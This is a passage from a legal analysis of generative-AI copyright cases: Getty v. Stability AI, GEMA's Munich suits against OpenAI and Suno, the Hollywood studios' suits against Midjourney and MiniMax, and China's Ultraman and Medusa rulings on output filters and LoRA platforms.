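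Stability also blamed its users because they typed the prompts. Smith held the company responsible, because a user has no control over the training data, while a developer can remove watermarked pictures from it. A picture made for a customer on Stability's own service was also part of Stability's trade, and a watermark on it could lead the customer to think Getty had supplied or licensed the material.

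If someone uses a sign identical to a registered trade mark for identical goods or services, the owner does not have to prove a likelihood of confusion. Getty won on this basis for examples of the iStock watermark from version 1. If the sign is only similar, the owner has to prove that confusion was likely, and Getty did so for iStock watermarks from version 1 and a Getty Images watermark from version 2. Image generators are bad at lettering, and garbled words can make it hard to show that a sign is identical to the mark.

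Smith nevertheless called the infringement "historic and extremely limited", as Shepherd and Wedderburn note. For version 1, she held Stability responsible only when people used its own online services, not when they downloaded the model from the pages of the Munich researchers who developed it. She tied her findings to particular example pictures and could not tell how often users had received similar ones. By October 2022, users worldwide had generated more than 170 million pictures on Stability's website. If one in 10,000 had carried a watermark, that would be 17,000 pictures, but nobody established the real rate or the share that went to UK users. Getty also claimed that the watermarks had damaged its reputation and the distinctiveness of its marks, for example by appearing on pornographic pictures, but it lost this claim for lack of proof. Smith did not rule on passing off, a related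 claim about misleading customers, because neither side had argued it in detail.

The finding is of little use against a current generator because, according to Mills & Reeve, newer versions of Stable Diffusion screen images to reduce watermarks. But a developer that trains on watermarked previews without cleaning them may be liable in the UK even if its model hasn't memorised any photographs.

### The appeal

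In December 2025 Smith gave Getty permission to appeal on secondary infringement but refused Stability permission to appeal on the trade marks (Popple and Acton, 2026). The Court of Appeal was due to hear Getty's case in the week of 9 November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. The court had not published a judgment by early December.

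Getty still argues that whether an article is an infringing copy under section 27(3) depends on how it was made, so the weights do not have to contain a picture. Stability defends Smith's view that an infringing copy must at some point have been a copy. English procedure also lets the winner of a trial defend the result on grounds that the judge rejected, so Stability may be able to revive its argument about physical objects. The record industry has intervened in the appeal because the same words of the act apply to music generators trained abroad.

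Fairhurst (2026), in *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*, doubts that the appeal raises a pure question of law, given what Getty conceded and what Smith found as fact. Those concessions will probably limit what the judges can say about memorisation. Even a win for Getty would not settle whether Stability's training infringed copyright in the country where it took place, which Getty is pursuing in its California lawsuit.

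### The Munich rulings

A week after Smith's judgment, a Munich court appeared to reach the opposite result. The music rights society GEMA had sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. The court found that GPT-4 and GPT-4o, the models behind ChatGPT, had memorised the lyrics.

Munich Regional Court I inferred from the outputs of OpenAI's model that it had memorised song lyrics. According to the headnotes in LG München I's *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), a court can establish memorisation by comparing the original with the answer to a simple prompt. If someone types little more than a song's title and receives its lyrics, the words must have come from somewhere other than the prompt. The court ruled that the memorised lyrics were a reproduction under German copyright law because the model contained them in a fixed form and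 a user could make them perceptible, if only indirectly, even though the model stored them as parameters and probabilities. OpenAI's appeal is pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)*.

GEMA's second case is more relevant to image generators. It concerns Suno, an American company whose music generator combines a token-predicting model with a diffusion model. The training data included the six disputed songs, among them "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young", which Suno had extracted from YouTube by getting round the site's download protection. GEMA's staff and lawyers entered each song's original lyrics, its title and a style such as "70s, Disco", but gave no instructions about melody, harmony or rhythm. Suno returned recordings that GEMA said reproduced the songs.

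LG München I (2026) records 176 identical prompts for "Atemlos durch die Nacht", a German pop hit, and 124 for "Big in Japan", but only four for "Mambo No. 5". Each prompt produced two recordings, and for each song GEMA submitted the one that showed the copying most clearly. This selection would badly distort an estimate of how often ordinary users receive a copy, but it weakens the evidence of memorisation much less. If each of the first 20 notes of a melody had just three plausible choices, there would be about 3.5 billion possible melodies, and the 352 recordings from 176 prompts would be very unlikely to include the right one by chance. Real melodies are more predictable, and the rhythm of the lyrics narrows the choice further, so a court should still consider how long and how close the match is.

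Complete Music Update's *Songwriter AI victory in Europe as GEMA beats Suno in copyright lawsuit* reports that Suno denied its model stored any training data. On 31 July 2026 the Munich Regional Court ruled against Suno. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, which also discard some of the original. They held that the model infringed copyright where it was stored on servers in Germany, and that Suno, not its users, was responsible for the outputs. King (2026) wrote in *Munich Regional Court stops Suno using GEMA protected music* that Suno was considering an appeal.

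The comparison with JPEG is good in that a JPEG file also stores numbers from which software calculates the pixels, rather than the pixel values themselves, and nobody doubts that it is a copy. The comparison is weaker in that a JPEG returns the same picture every time someone opens it, whereas GEMA had to choose among recordings that varied. The model also uses the same weights for every song, so Suno can't delete "Daddy Cool" from it as it could delete a file.

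### Different law or different facts?

*The Freelance* describes the Suno ruling as directly contradicting Smith's. This overstates the conflict, because she had very different facts in front of her:

| | Getty v. Stability AI | GEMA v. OpenAI | GEMA v. Suno |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in dispute | Photographs and films | Nine song lyrics | Five songs and one chorus |
| Did the owner say the weights held copies? | No | Yes | Yes |
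| Evidence that the model had memorised these works | None | Lyrics returned for simple prompts | Songs returned for lyrics, title and style |
| Is the model a copy? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Position in early December 2026 | Appeal judgment awaited | Appeal pending | Suno was considering an appeal in July |

The two courts could have agreed on the law and still reached these results. Under Smith's rule, a model that stores a work could be an infringing copy, and the Munich court found that two models did store works. The Munich court did not need Getty's argument that unlicensed copying during training makes a model an infringing copy even if it has memorised nothing, so its rulings do not support that argument.

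English and German courts may yet disagree about what it means to store a work. The facts recorded in the Suno case include that the model did not contain the original audio files as such, and the experts in London agreed that Stable Diffusion did not directly store pixel values. The Munich court still found that there was a copy, because users could get the songs back out. Smith did not have to decide whether that would be enough in the UK. The act's wording, "storing the work in any medium by electronic means", seems broad enough, and an English judge who treats a JPEG as a copy would have some trouble explaining why weights from which a work can be recovered are different.

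The courts do differ on territory. GEMA won an order against Suno's training in the United States. The German judges applied American law to that training and rejected the fair use defence. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* points out that they could hear this part of the case only under a special German rule for collecting societies, which is closed to other rights holders. A photo agency such as Getty could not have used it.

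The Munich approach gives owners a strong claim, but only over works they can recover from the model. Most photographers whose pictures helped to train Stable Diffusion could not prove that theirs are recoverable, so Getty's broader theory would have helped them more. The owner of one of the 107 pictures that researchers did recover is in a better position. If an English court accepted that the weights contain the picture, every download of the model in the UK would make another copy there, and the owner could sue over those downloads without relying on section 27(3).

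## Hollywood studios v. Midjourney and MiniMax: who answers for infringing outputs

Disney and Universal sued Midjourney on 11 June 2025, in the first case by major Hollywood studios against a generative AI company, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory. Warner Bros. sued Midjourney that September, and in the same month all three studios sued MiniMax, which runs Hailuo AI, a Chinese image and video generator. The suits also cover training, but their focus on outputs set them apart from most earlier AI cases, as Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* (2025) pointed out. A film studio that sues over its characters does not have to extract any training images from the generator.

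### The prompts and the missing filter

Disney and Universal's *Complaint for Direct Copyright Infringement and Secondary Copyright Infringement* (2025) contains 31 of the studios' own prompts and the pictures that Midjourney returned. Most of the prompts named a character or a film. The studios added experiments with version 6 of Midjourney that the AI researcher Gary Marcus and the film artist Reid Southen had published in January 2024. Some prompts named no character at all:

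| Prompt | Who typed it | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| "Yoda with lightsaber, IMAX" | Studios | Yoda |
| "Pixar" | Studios | Sulley from *Monsters, Inc.* |
| "Superhero fight scene" | Studios | Spider-Man |
| "animated toys" (plus settings) | Marcus and Southen | Characters from *Toy Story* |
| "screencap" | Marcus and Southen | Spider-Man, Loki and Elsa |

A "screencap" is a still from a film or programme. Websites often use the word beside pictures from famous films, which is probably why the model associates the two. Marcus and Southen also obtained copies of stills from *Avengers: Infinity War*, so some outputs may infringe copyright in a particular frame as well as in a character.

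Midjourney already refuses some requests, including those for nudity and certain kinds of violence. The studios argue that it could also reject prompts that ask for their characters and check finished pictures for them. They say that other AI companies do this. Disney and Universal each sent Midjourney a letter of complaint before suing. Midjourney admitted that it had not replied to either letter and had no measures specific to the studios' works, but it denied that it needed any.

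The studios are only partly right to call these measures simple. Midjourney could quickly block the word "Yoda" in prompts, but it can hardly block a generic phrase like "animated toys". To catch images of Buzz Lightyear generated from that phrase, it would need an output filter that recognises the character.

Warner Bros. brought similar claims over Superman, Bugs Bunny and other characters. Like Disney and Universal, it wants up to $150,000 for each infringed work, according to Value the Markets' *Warner Bros. sues Midjourney for AI-generated images of Superman*. In November 2025, Judge John Kronstadt of the federal court in Los Angeles approved an agreement to combine the two cases, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*.

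### Midjourney's defence

Midjourney (2025) answered Disney and Universal's complaint on 6 August, with fair use as its main defence. It says its models learned general patterns from billions of public pictures, much as people learn to draw, and it cites the two rulings of June 2025 on training with books. Those rulings did not concern infringing outputs, so a court could find the training fair and still find that a picture of Yoda infringes.

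Midjourney calls its platform an instrument for its users' expression, and its terms of service forbid them to infringe anyone's rights. Midjourney also says it cannot know whether a picture infringes until the copyright owner complains and explains how someone is using the picture, since people draw famous characters for lawful reasons such as non-commercial fan art, trying out ideas and social commentary.

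Midjourney has a point, because a picture of Homer Simpson may be lawful in a parody and unlawful on a mug. But Midjourney also blocks nudity, most of which is lawful, so it is evidently willing to lose some lawful pictures when it wants to filter.

Midjourney also argues that the studios should have used its takedown procedure. Under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a website can avoid damages for material it stores at a user's direction if, among other conditions, it removes the material when the copyright owner gives notice. Takedowns could work for Midjourney's Explore page, a searchable public gallery of pictures it has generated for subscribers, but they would not stop the generator from producing the same character again. The protection may not apply at all if the court decides that the pictures come from Midjourney and not from its users.

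### Who makes the picture?

A defendant infringes copyright directly only if it did the copying itself, a requirement American courts call volitional conduct. In the federal appeals court that covers California, the copyright owner must show that a company did more than run an automatic system that responds to its users, for example that it selected the material or set the copying in motion. A copy shop therefore does not directly infringe when a customer photocopies a novel on its machine.

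In a 2014 dissent about television streaming, Justice Antonin Scalia contrasted copy shops, whose customers choose what to copy, with video-on-demand services, which choose the films they offer. The studios have written their complaint to present Midjourney as more like the video service. They call Midjourney a "virtual vending machine", which the operator stocks even though the customer presses the button, and they stress that the company selected the works it trained on.

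The word "selected" overstates what Midjourney did. According to the complaint, its chief executive, David Holz, described the collection of training data as grabbing everything available. A company that collects data this way does not choose Yoda as a video service chooses a film. The studios can answer that Midjourney was free to leave their films out, and that a copy shop's machine cannot produce an image of Yoda unless the customer brings one.

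The wording of the prompt may decide some of these disputes. Someone who types "Yoda with lightsaber" has chosen the character, so a court could plausibly treat the user as the copier. But if someone types "Superhero fight scene" and the model produces Spider-Man, it would be odd to hold that the user copied him and the company did not. Prompts that name no character are therefore the studios' best evidence of direct infringement, although they are also the hardest to filter. The Explore page raises a separate issue because Midjourney runs that gallery itself, and public display is one of the copyright owner's exclusive rights.

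Whether the user or Midjourney makes the picture also affects whose purpose counts for fair use. If the user makes it, the court looks at what she did with it. A teacher who generates Homer Simpson for a lesson on satire may have a good defence, and if she has not infringed, Midjourney cannot be secondarily liable for her picture. But if Midjourney makes it, the purpose that counts is the company's, which is to sell subscriptions. A federal appeals court held in 1996 that a commercial copy shop could not rely on its student customers' educational purpose.

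Disney and Universal have prepared for both answers, and their fallback claim covers two kinds of secondary liability:

| Claim | What the studios have to prove | Some of their evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Direct infringement | Midjourney itself copied, displayed or distributed their works | It trained the model, the model draws the pictures, and the Explore page displays them |
| Vicarious liability | Midjourney could control its users' infringement and profited directly from it | It moderates prompts and charges $10 to $120 a month |
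| Contributory liability | Midjourney intended its users to infringe | The Explore page shows subscribers' pictures of the characters with the prompts that produced them |

### Cox v. Sony

Nine months after Disney and Universal sued, the Supreme Court made contributory liability much harder to prove. Sony and other music companies had sued Cox Communications, an internet provider, over its subscribers' infringement. They relied on more than 163,000 notices that a monitoring firm had sent about those subscribers, according to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026). They argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their fees while it cut off customers who didn't pay. A jury had awarded them $1 billion.

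On 25 March 2026 all nine justices sided with Cox. Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company does not infringe merely because it serves the public knowing that some customers will infringe, as quoted in Music Business Worldwide's *US Supreme Court sides with Cox Communications in landmark music piracy case*. The provider must intend its service to be used for infringement. A copyright owner can prove that intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) explains. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but disagreed with the new limits. She would have kept an older test under which a company could also be liable for materially contributing to infringement, according to AIPLA's *Supreme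 Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications* (2026).

Few general image generators are likely to count as tailored to infringement, since most of what people ask them for, such as birthday cards and kitchen designs, doesn't copy anyone's character. The idea goes back to the Supreme Court's 1984 decision against Disney and Universal, which had sued over video recorders. Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman* uses that decision as its main comparison.

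The leading case on inducement is the Supreme Court's 2005 decision against Grokster, a file-sharing company. The Court found evidence of intent in Grokster's efforts to attract former users of Napster, an earlier service that the courts had shut down. It also considered Grokster's failure to develop a filter and its advertising income, which rose with use of the software. But the Court added in a footnote that the lack of a filter could not prove intent by itself if the product had substantial lawful uses.

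Disney and Universal wrote much of their contributory infringement claim to fit the law as it stood before Cox. At that time, the federal appeals court covering California asked whether a company knew of specific infringing material and failed to take simple measures against it. That is why the studios attached their letters to the complaint and repeatedly stressed how easy a filter would be. After Cox, knowledge and an easy remedy are not enough, and the studios have to point to evidence that the company encouraged infringement.

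### Midjourney's motion and the studios' reply

In July 2026, Midjourney asked Judge Kronstadt to rule against the contributory infringement claims without a trial. It followed a strategy that had already worked for OpenAI, according to Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Citing Supreme Court's decision in Cox, Midjourney asks for judgment* (2026). MLex's *Midjourney moves for judgment against Disney, Warner's US copyright claims* (2026) reports Midjourney's arguments that a service is not liable just because some of its users exploit it, and that neither complaint alleges that it actively encouraged infringement.

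The studios replied in August that the motion ignores vicarious liability and that their complaints contain many allegations about Midjourney's intent, according to MLex's *Warner, Disney oppose judgment in US copyright case against Midjourney* (2026). They also argued that Cox does not protect a company that intentionally promotes infringement and that Midjourney was misreading it, Law360 reported. Midjourney answered that the studios were relying on unreasonable inferences and the conduct of third parties, according to MLex's *Midjourney replies, supports of judgment vs. Disney, Warner US copyright claims* (2026). The motion was pending in mid-October, and no ruling had been reported by early December.

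Midjourney has the stronger argument on some points. Disney and Universal cite Reddit posts by people who shared pictures of Darth Vader and Shrek, but Midjourney did not write those posts. The studios also allege that Midjourney uses their characters in its marketing, but Midjourney pointed out in its answer that this part of the complaint gives no examples.

The studios' best argument rests on Midjourney's Explore page. Searching it for "Iron Man" brings up a page of Iron Man pictures, and the studios say Midjourney also shows the prompts, which subscribers can copy to make their own. A gallery of users' pictures is weaker evidence of intent than an advertisement, particularly if it fills up automatically. But the studios allege that Midjourney curates the search results, and because the judge has to accept the facts in the complaint on this kind of motion, that allegation may be just enough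 for the claim to survive.

Other courts have applied Cox by considering particular features separately from the product as a whole. In a suit by authors against the chip company NVIDIA, the contributory claim survived because NVIDIA's software toolkit allegedly included scripts that downloaded a dataset containing their books, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *How Courts Are Starting to Apply Cox*. NVIDIA had compared the whole toolkit to Cox's internet service. The studios can similarly ask Kronstadt to consider the Explore page, not only the generator as a whole.

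Even if Midjourney wins this motion completely, it will still face the direct and vicarious claims. Vicarious liability does not depend on intent, and Midjourney has admitted that it has "the right and ability to moderate user prompts", so the dispute over that claim will mostly be about whether Midjourney benefits financially from the infringement. In 2024, before Cox reached the Supreme Court, an appeals court threw out the jury's finding of vicarious liability because Cox's subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether they infringed or not. Midjourney also charges monthly fees. But courts in California ask whether the infringing material attracts customers, and the studios allege that people subscribe partly to get their characters.

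### MiniMax and its advertisements

The studios had stronger evidence of encouragement in the MiniMax case. MiniMax called its Hailuo AI a "Hollywood studio in your pocket" and advertised it on WeChat, TikTok and Instagram with generated pictures and videos of the studios' characters, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax*. It also ran paid partnerships with Instagram users who showed off such pictures. MiniMax carried on after the studios sent a letter demanding that it stop.

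In May 2026, Judge Stanley Blumenfeld rejected MiniMax's several grounds for dismissal, including the claim that an American court had no power over the defendants, one company in Shanghai and another in Singapore. He held that they had enough connection with the United States because they had applied to register MINIMAX as an American trade mark. It seems fair that a company which asks the United States to protect its brand should also answer there for its treatment of other people's rights. The finding is provisional, however, because the two sides had offered competing evidence and the judge had to resolve it in the studios' favour at this stage, as MLex's *Minimax fails to beat US copyright infringement claims by movie studios* (2026) notes. Even if the studios win, they may have trouble collecting damages in China.

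MiniMax also argued that the studios had not shown valid, registered copyrights in the characters, separate from their copyrights in the films. Judge Blumenfeld applied the Ninth Circuit's test for distinctive characters, citing that court's Batmobile decision, and found that the complaint identified dozens of characters that met it. A studio can therefore rely on its registration of *Toy Story* when it sues over Buzz Lightyear.

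The studios' lawyers had generated the sample outputs themselves. Blumenfeld accepted the samples as plausible evidence that Hailuo AI readily produces infringing pictures on request, which was enough for the direct claim to continue. The ruling suggests that a court will not reject a studio's examples at the outset merely because its lawyers typed the prompts.

The contributory claim continued because of the advertisements, which Blumenfeld found would be affirmative steps to induce infringement if the studios can prove them. An advertisement is the company's own act, aimed at people who have not yet made anything. If it shows a superhero beside the generator's name, viewers learn that they can generate that superhero too. This is much closer to Grokster's pursuit of Napster users than to Cox's sale of internet connections, and a court need not infer anything from what the company failed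 to do.

His ruling does not bind Kronstadt, who sits in the same court, and Midjourney can fairly say that nobody has accused it of a comparable campaign. The most important difference between the cases may be how the companies promoted their generators, even though both generators draw the characters on request.

### The training data and the studios' own AI

On 29 September 2026 Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement under which Midjourney must give the studios all the image and video data it used to train versions 4 to 8 of its image model and its video model. PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol* (2026) lists the terms. The copy must include captions and other stored information, and go into cloud storage controlled by the studios' lawyers and experts. A named person at Midjourney must declare under penalty of perjury that nothing is missing, and the studios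 can question that person. The two sides share the cost.

This is far more than the artists in the Andersen case can see, and it could help with the dispute about outputs. The studios' experts can count how many stills from each film are in the data and read their captions. If Midjourney removed some kinds of pictures but kept thousands of film stills, the claim that it selected the studios' works will look stronger. The experts can also compare outputs directly with the training pictures.

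Midjourney wanted to look into the studios' own use of AI. It argues that the studios have "unclean hands", meaning they cannot fairly complain about a practice they follow themselves. It says many dozens of its subscribers have Disney or Universal email addresses.

On 15 June 2026, Richlin granted only part of Midjourney's request. *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* (2026), a post on the law professor Rebecca Tushnet's blog, describes the order. The studios must produce documents, including any training data, about generative AI that makes pictures or videos for consumers and features the works in the case, because this is relevant to the market for those works. They do not have to produce documents about AI that they use only internally. Richlin reasoned that fair use depends on what the defendant did with the works, and that courts consistently reject the argument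 that everyone else does it too.

Midjourney asked Kronstadt to lift this limit, Moon (2026) reported in July in *Midjourney wants the Hollywood studios that sued it to show the court*. The company argues that the studios can now choose the documents that support their account of market harm and withhold those that would help its defence. It says that if the studios train models on other people's work to draw storyboards, that would show an industry custom. The studios' lawyer, David Singer, called the request a fishing expedition, according to Сизов (2026) in *Midjourney*. Both sides had finished their written arguments on the request by late July, according to Mealey's *Discovery Ruling, Post-Cox Claim Viability Briefed In Midjourney AI Case* (2026).

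The studios can also withhold the prompts they tried but left out of the complaint. Richlin treated these as lawyers' preparation for a lawsuit, which the other side can almost never see. Tushnet objects that this makes it harder to find out how difficult it is to get an infringing picture, which matters if a company wants credit for its safeguards. A studio that needed 31 attempts to get 31 pictures of its characters has a much better case than one that needed 3,000.

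Subscribers' prompts should give a better answer than the studios' own tests. According to Richlin, tens of millions of prompts are associated with the studios' works, and the parties were finalising a plan to examine a statistical sample. Suppose there are 20 million such prompts and experts check 1,000 at random. If 700 of those produced a studio's character, the true share is probably between 67% and 73%, or 13.4 to 14.6 million prompts. The sample would also show what customers asked for, which lawyers' tests cannot.

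In 2025 the parties expected a 14-day trial and proposed timetables that ran well into 2027, according to Graphic Policy's *Disney and Universal vs. Midjourney takes its Next Steps* (2025).

### With and without a filter

If a court decides that the operator makes the pictures, a filter is no defence to direct infringement. A filter reduces the number of infringing pictures, but the operator is liable for any that get through, however hard it tried to stop them.

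American statutory damages depend on the number of works infringed, not the number of copies, so a filter that reduces the number of infringing pictures may not reduce the damages. Suppose a generator can draw characters from 100 registered films, and a filter stops 95% of requests for each film. The remaining 5% still infringe all 100 works. A filter that stopped every request for 95 of the films and none for the other five would leave only five works to pay for, even if it let just as many pictures through. The studios can instead claim Midjourney's profits from the infringement, and the number of pictures would then matter more.

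A filter can also reduce the damages for each work. The usual maximum is $30,000 per work, but it rises to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. For 100 works, the maximum would therefore rise from $3 million to $15 million. An operator risks the higher maximum if it receives a letter from Disney and then releases a new version without adding a filter. Installing a serious filter gives it a good argument that any remaining infringement was not wilful.

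The lack of a filter matters less to contributory liability than it did before Cox. An operator that never encourages infringement is probably safe from this claim even if it filters nothing. But the lack of a filter can still support other evidence of intent, as it did against Grokster. If MiniMax had used a filter, its advertisements would still be evidence against it, but it would have been harder to argue that the company wanted its users to do what the advertisements showed.

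Vicarious liability gives operators the strongest reason to filter. It applies to a company that could stop the infringement, profits from it and lets it continue. A copyright filter could be used as evidence that an operator has this control, which might discourage it from adding one. Midjourney gains little by leaving copyrighted characters unfiltered, however, because its filters for nudity and violence already provide much the same evidence. Cox had no direct control over what its subscribers did with their connections, whereas Midjourney receives every prompt and produces every picture.

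Disney and Universal are asking the court to forbid Midjourney from copying their works and from offering its generator without "appropriate copyright protection measures". They are not asking it to shut Midjourney down. They don't define "appropriate", so a judge who grants the order will have to decide whether blocking the characters' names is enough, how many infringing pictures the measures may miss, and what happens to users who want a parody.

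## The Ultraman judgments in China and court-ordered filters

Chinese courts have already had to decide how well a filter must work. In 2024, courts in Guangzhou and Hangzhou each held an online image service liable for pictures of Ultraman, a giant superhero who has appeared on Japanese television since 1966. The Shanghai company that brought both cases holds the exclusive Chinese licence from Tsuburaya Productions, the Japanese studio that owns the character.

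### The website that drew Ultraman

The Guangzhou defendant ran a website that the court called "Tab" to conceal its name. Tab offered a chatbot and a picture generator, using another firm's model. When a paying member asked for Ultraman, the site returned a picture of him.

The court ruled on 8 February 2024, one month and three days after the case began, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*. It was possibly the first court anywhere to hold the operator of a generative AI service directly liable for copyright infringement, according to the published record of the Guangzhou Internet Court (2024).

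Tab's operator argued that its users' prompts determined the pictures and that it could not control what they typed, according to Mondaq's *Guangzhou Court Makes Landmark Decision on AIGC Copyright Infringement*. It also blamed the firm that supplied the model. The court rejected both arguments. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, place duties on the service provider, which in this case was the operator.

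The court found that the pictures infringed the right of reproduction where they repeated Ultraman's original features, and the right of adaptation where they combined those features with new ones. Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) list only these two rights in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. Wolters Kluwer's *“Awaken, the warrior of light” What lessons can we learn from Ultraman?* also lists the right to make a work available online.

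Ultraman is so famous in China that the court thought the defendant could have had access to the original pictures. It then compared those pictures with the outputs, without requiring the licensee to find Ultraman in anyone's training data. Jiang and Wu (2024), in *The world's first case involving a generative artificial intelligence*, say the court's focus on the duty of care shifted the burden of proving causation to the defendant. This spared the licensee the kind of search through terabytes of data that the artists suing Stability AI have faced.

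The licensee asked for RMB 300,000 (about $42,000) and received RMB 10,000, including its expenses. The court considered Ultraman's fame, but also that only paying members could get the pictures and that the company had tried to block the pictures as soon as it received the court papers.

The court also refused to order the company to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the pictures came from another firm's model. Mondaq's *Copyright Infringement Risks and Judicial Practices* reads this as a sign that Chinese judges would rather block infringing results than undo training. That may be so, but the court's reason was narrower and would not help a developer that had trained its own model and still had the dataset.

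### When is a filter good enough?

Tab's operator had blocked every prompt containing the word "Ultraman". At trial, the licensee showed that a user could still get the character by typing "Tiga", the name of a hero in the series. Slightly changed wording also worked, according to HFG's *Ultraman defeats AI generated copies*. The court ordered the company to improve its measures until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced pictures substantially similar to the protected works.

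This standard depends on what ordinary users can do, so the company doesn't have to stop someone determined to get round the filter, but it does have to block more than the character's name. A sensible list would include the individual heroes, their nicknames and common misspellings, in every language the site accepts. Such a list can also block unrelated requests. Ace, Zero and Taro are all Ultraman heroes, so an English-language site that blocked those words would refuse requests for pictures of an ace of spades or a taro root.

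An output filter that recognised Ultraman in the finished picture would avoid this problem, and the order left the company free to choose its methods. But the court set no maximum failure rate. If 1,000 ordinary prompts produced Ultraman five times, the two sides could argue about whether the company had obeyed the order.

The court also criticised the company for omitting three things required by the Interim Measures: a convenient way for rights holders to complain, a warning that users must not infringe other people's rights, and a label showing that the site's pictures were AI-generated. The complaints channel is the most useful of the three for a filter, because the licensee could have used it to report that the prompt "Tiga" still produced pictures of Ultraman. A warning probably does little to deter someone who wants a superhero on a birthday card. A label keeps viewers from mistaking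 the picture for an official one but doesn't prevent the copying.

These duties matter more when a court decides whether to award damages. Chinese law generally requires fault for damages, and the court treated the omissions as evidence of fault. An operator that had met all three duties and maintained a decent filter would have had a better argument against paying, even if the court still ordered it to stop generating the pictures.

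### Add-on models and the companies that host them

The Hangzhou case concerned LoRAs, short for low-rank adaptations. A LoRA is a small file that changes how an existing generator draws, usually so that it reproduces one character or style reliably. The original weights stay the same, and the software adds a correction to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

Here $W$ is one of the model's tables of weights, and $B$ and $A$ are two thinner tables that a user trains on a few pictures. If $W$ has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a $B$ and $A$ that are 8 numbers wide contain 16,000 between them. A user can therefore train a LoRA with little computing power and share it with anyone who has the same base model.

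Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology ran a platform where users uploaded pictures of Ultraman, chose a base model, adjusted the settings and trained LoRAs. They could publish the LoRAs for others, who added them to a base model and typed prompts to generate more pictures of him. The Ultraman licensee sued the company on 20 February 2024, twelve days after winning in Guangzhou, according to the dates in CMS's *Shanghai Xinchuanghua Cultural Development v Hangzhou Shuimu Intelligent Technology*.

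The Hangzhou Internet Court ruled on 25 September 2024 that the platform had not infringed directly, because there was no evidence that it had supplied the infringing content itself. The court did find that it had contributed to its users' infringement. The platform argued that it was a neutral service using open-source models, and claimed the "safe harbour" that protects Chinese internet services from liability for users' uploads under certain conditions. The court answered that the company should have known about the infringement and had failed to take reasonable precautions.

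The platform's homepage displayed Ultraman pictures and LoRAs under "Recommendations" and "IP Works", according to China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* (2025). The "IP Works" label made it hard for the platform to claim that it hadn't noticed the characters. The platform also earned money from memberships and points, and rewarded users for publishing models.

The court also gave a more technical reason. An ordinary generator's output is fairly unpredictable, but a LoRA trained on Ultraman consistently draws him with the same features. According to Hogan Lovells, the court considered this consistency a key factor because it made infringement foreseeable. The reasoning is sound, and it applies more strongly to a LoRA than to a general model that has learned thousands of characters. The host can also remove an Ultraman LoRA without affecting the generator's other images.

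In its terms, the platform said it would not review user uploads, and the evidence did not clearly show that it had put a complaints channel in an obvious place. It blocked some of the pictures and started checking for intellectual property only after the licensee sued. The court took this as proof that the platform could have acted earlier.

The court ordered the platform to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs, stop offering those LoRAs and take effective measures against further infringement. The plaintiff had again claimed RMB 300,000, and the court awarded RMB 30,000. It refused to order the deletion of all Ultraman material because people may lawfully use some of it for study, research or their own enjoyment, according to Mondaq's *Landmark Ruling on AI Generated Content and Copyright Infringement in China*.

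The licensee appealed, mainly to argue that the platform had also committed unfair competition. The Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court dismissed the appeal on 30 December 2024. It said a platform should set reasonable terms of use, give users guidance and monitor effectively, so that it can find and remove potentially infringing content promptly. How much a platform must do depends on its ability to manage the information on its service.

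The appeal court also viewed the late safeguards more favourably, citing them as a sign that the platform did not set out to compete unfairly. The lower court had held them against the platform because they came too late. Both views are reasonable, since the appeal court was considering the platform's honesty and the lower court its carelessness. Carelessness was enough for contributory liability in Hangzhou, but the film studios suing Midjourney in the United States have to show intent for the equivalent claim.

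### The Medusa case

On 3 November 2025 the Jinshan District People's Court in Shanghai reached a different result on similar facts. A user named Li had trained a LoRA on pictures of Medusa, a character in the Chinese animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it on an AI platform, where other users could then generate images of her. The court ordered Li to pay RMB 50,000 but did not hold the platform liable, according to the OECD's *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement* (2025).

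| | Guangzhou | Hangzhou | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character | Ultraman | Ultraman | Medusa |
| Where the ability to draw the character came from | A model supplied by another firm | LoRAs trained by users | A LoRA trained by one user |
| Platform's liability | Direct | Contributory | None |
| Complaints channel | None that was easy to use | No clear evidence of a prominent one | Yes |
| Damages | RMB 10,000 from the platform | RMB 30,000 from the platform | RMB 50,000 from the user |

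According to Chambers' *Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), the Shanghai platform had a complaints mechanism and intellectual property rules in its user agreement, and there was no evidence that it was at fault. It had also met its takedown duties. The result is therefore consistent with the duty that the Hangzhou courts described, even though the Hangzhou platform lost. The character's name may also have helped the Shanghai platform. "Ultraman" in a LoRA's title points to one franchise, but anyone may draw the Medusa of Greek myth, so blocking the name "Medusa" would stop many lawful pictures.

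In *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company*, the court found that Li, a user, had copied the character for commercial purposes while collecting the pictures and while training, publishing and using the LoRA. Someone who trains an add-on for sale therefore can't assume that only its outputs carry legal risk. In November 2026, the same court published a white paper on AI infringement that also discusses copied anime characters and platforms' liability, according to 上观新闻's *AI侵权怎么判？* (2026).

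### Is the duty too vague?

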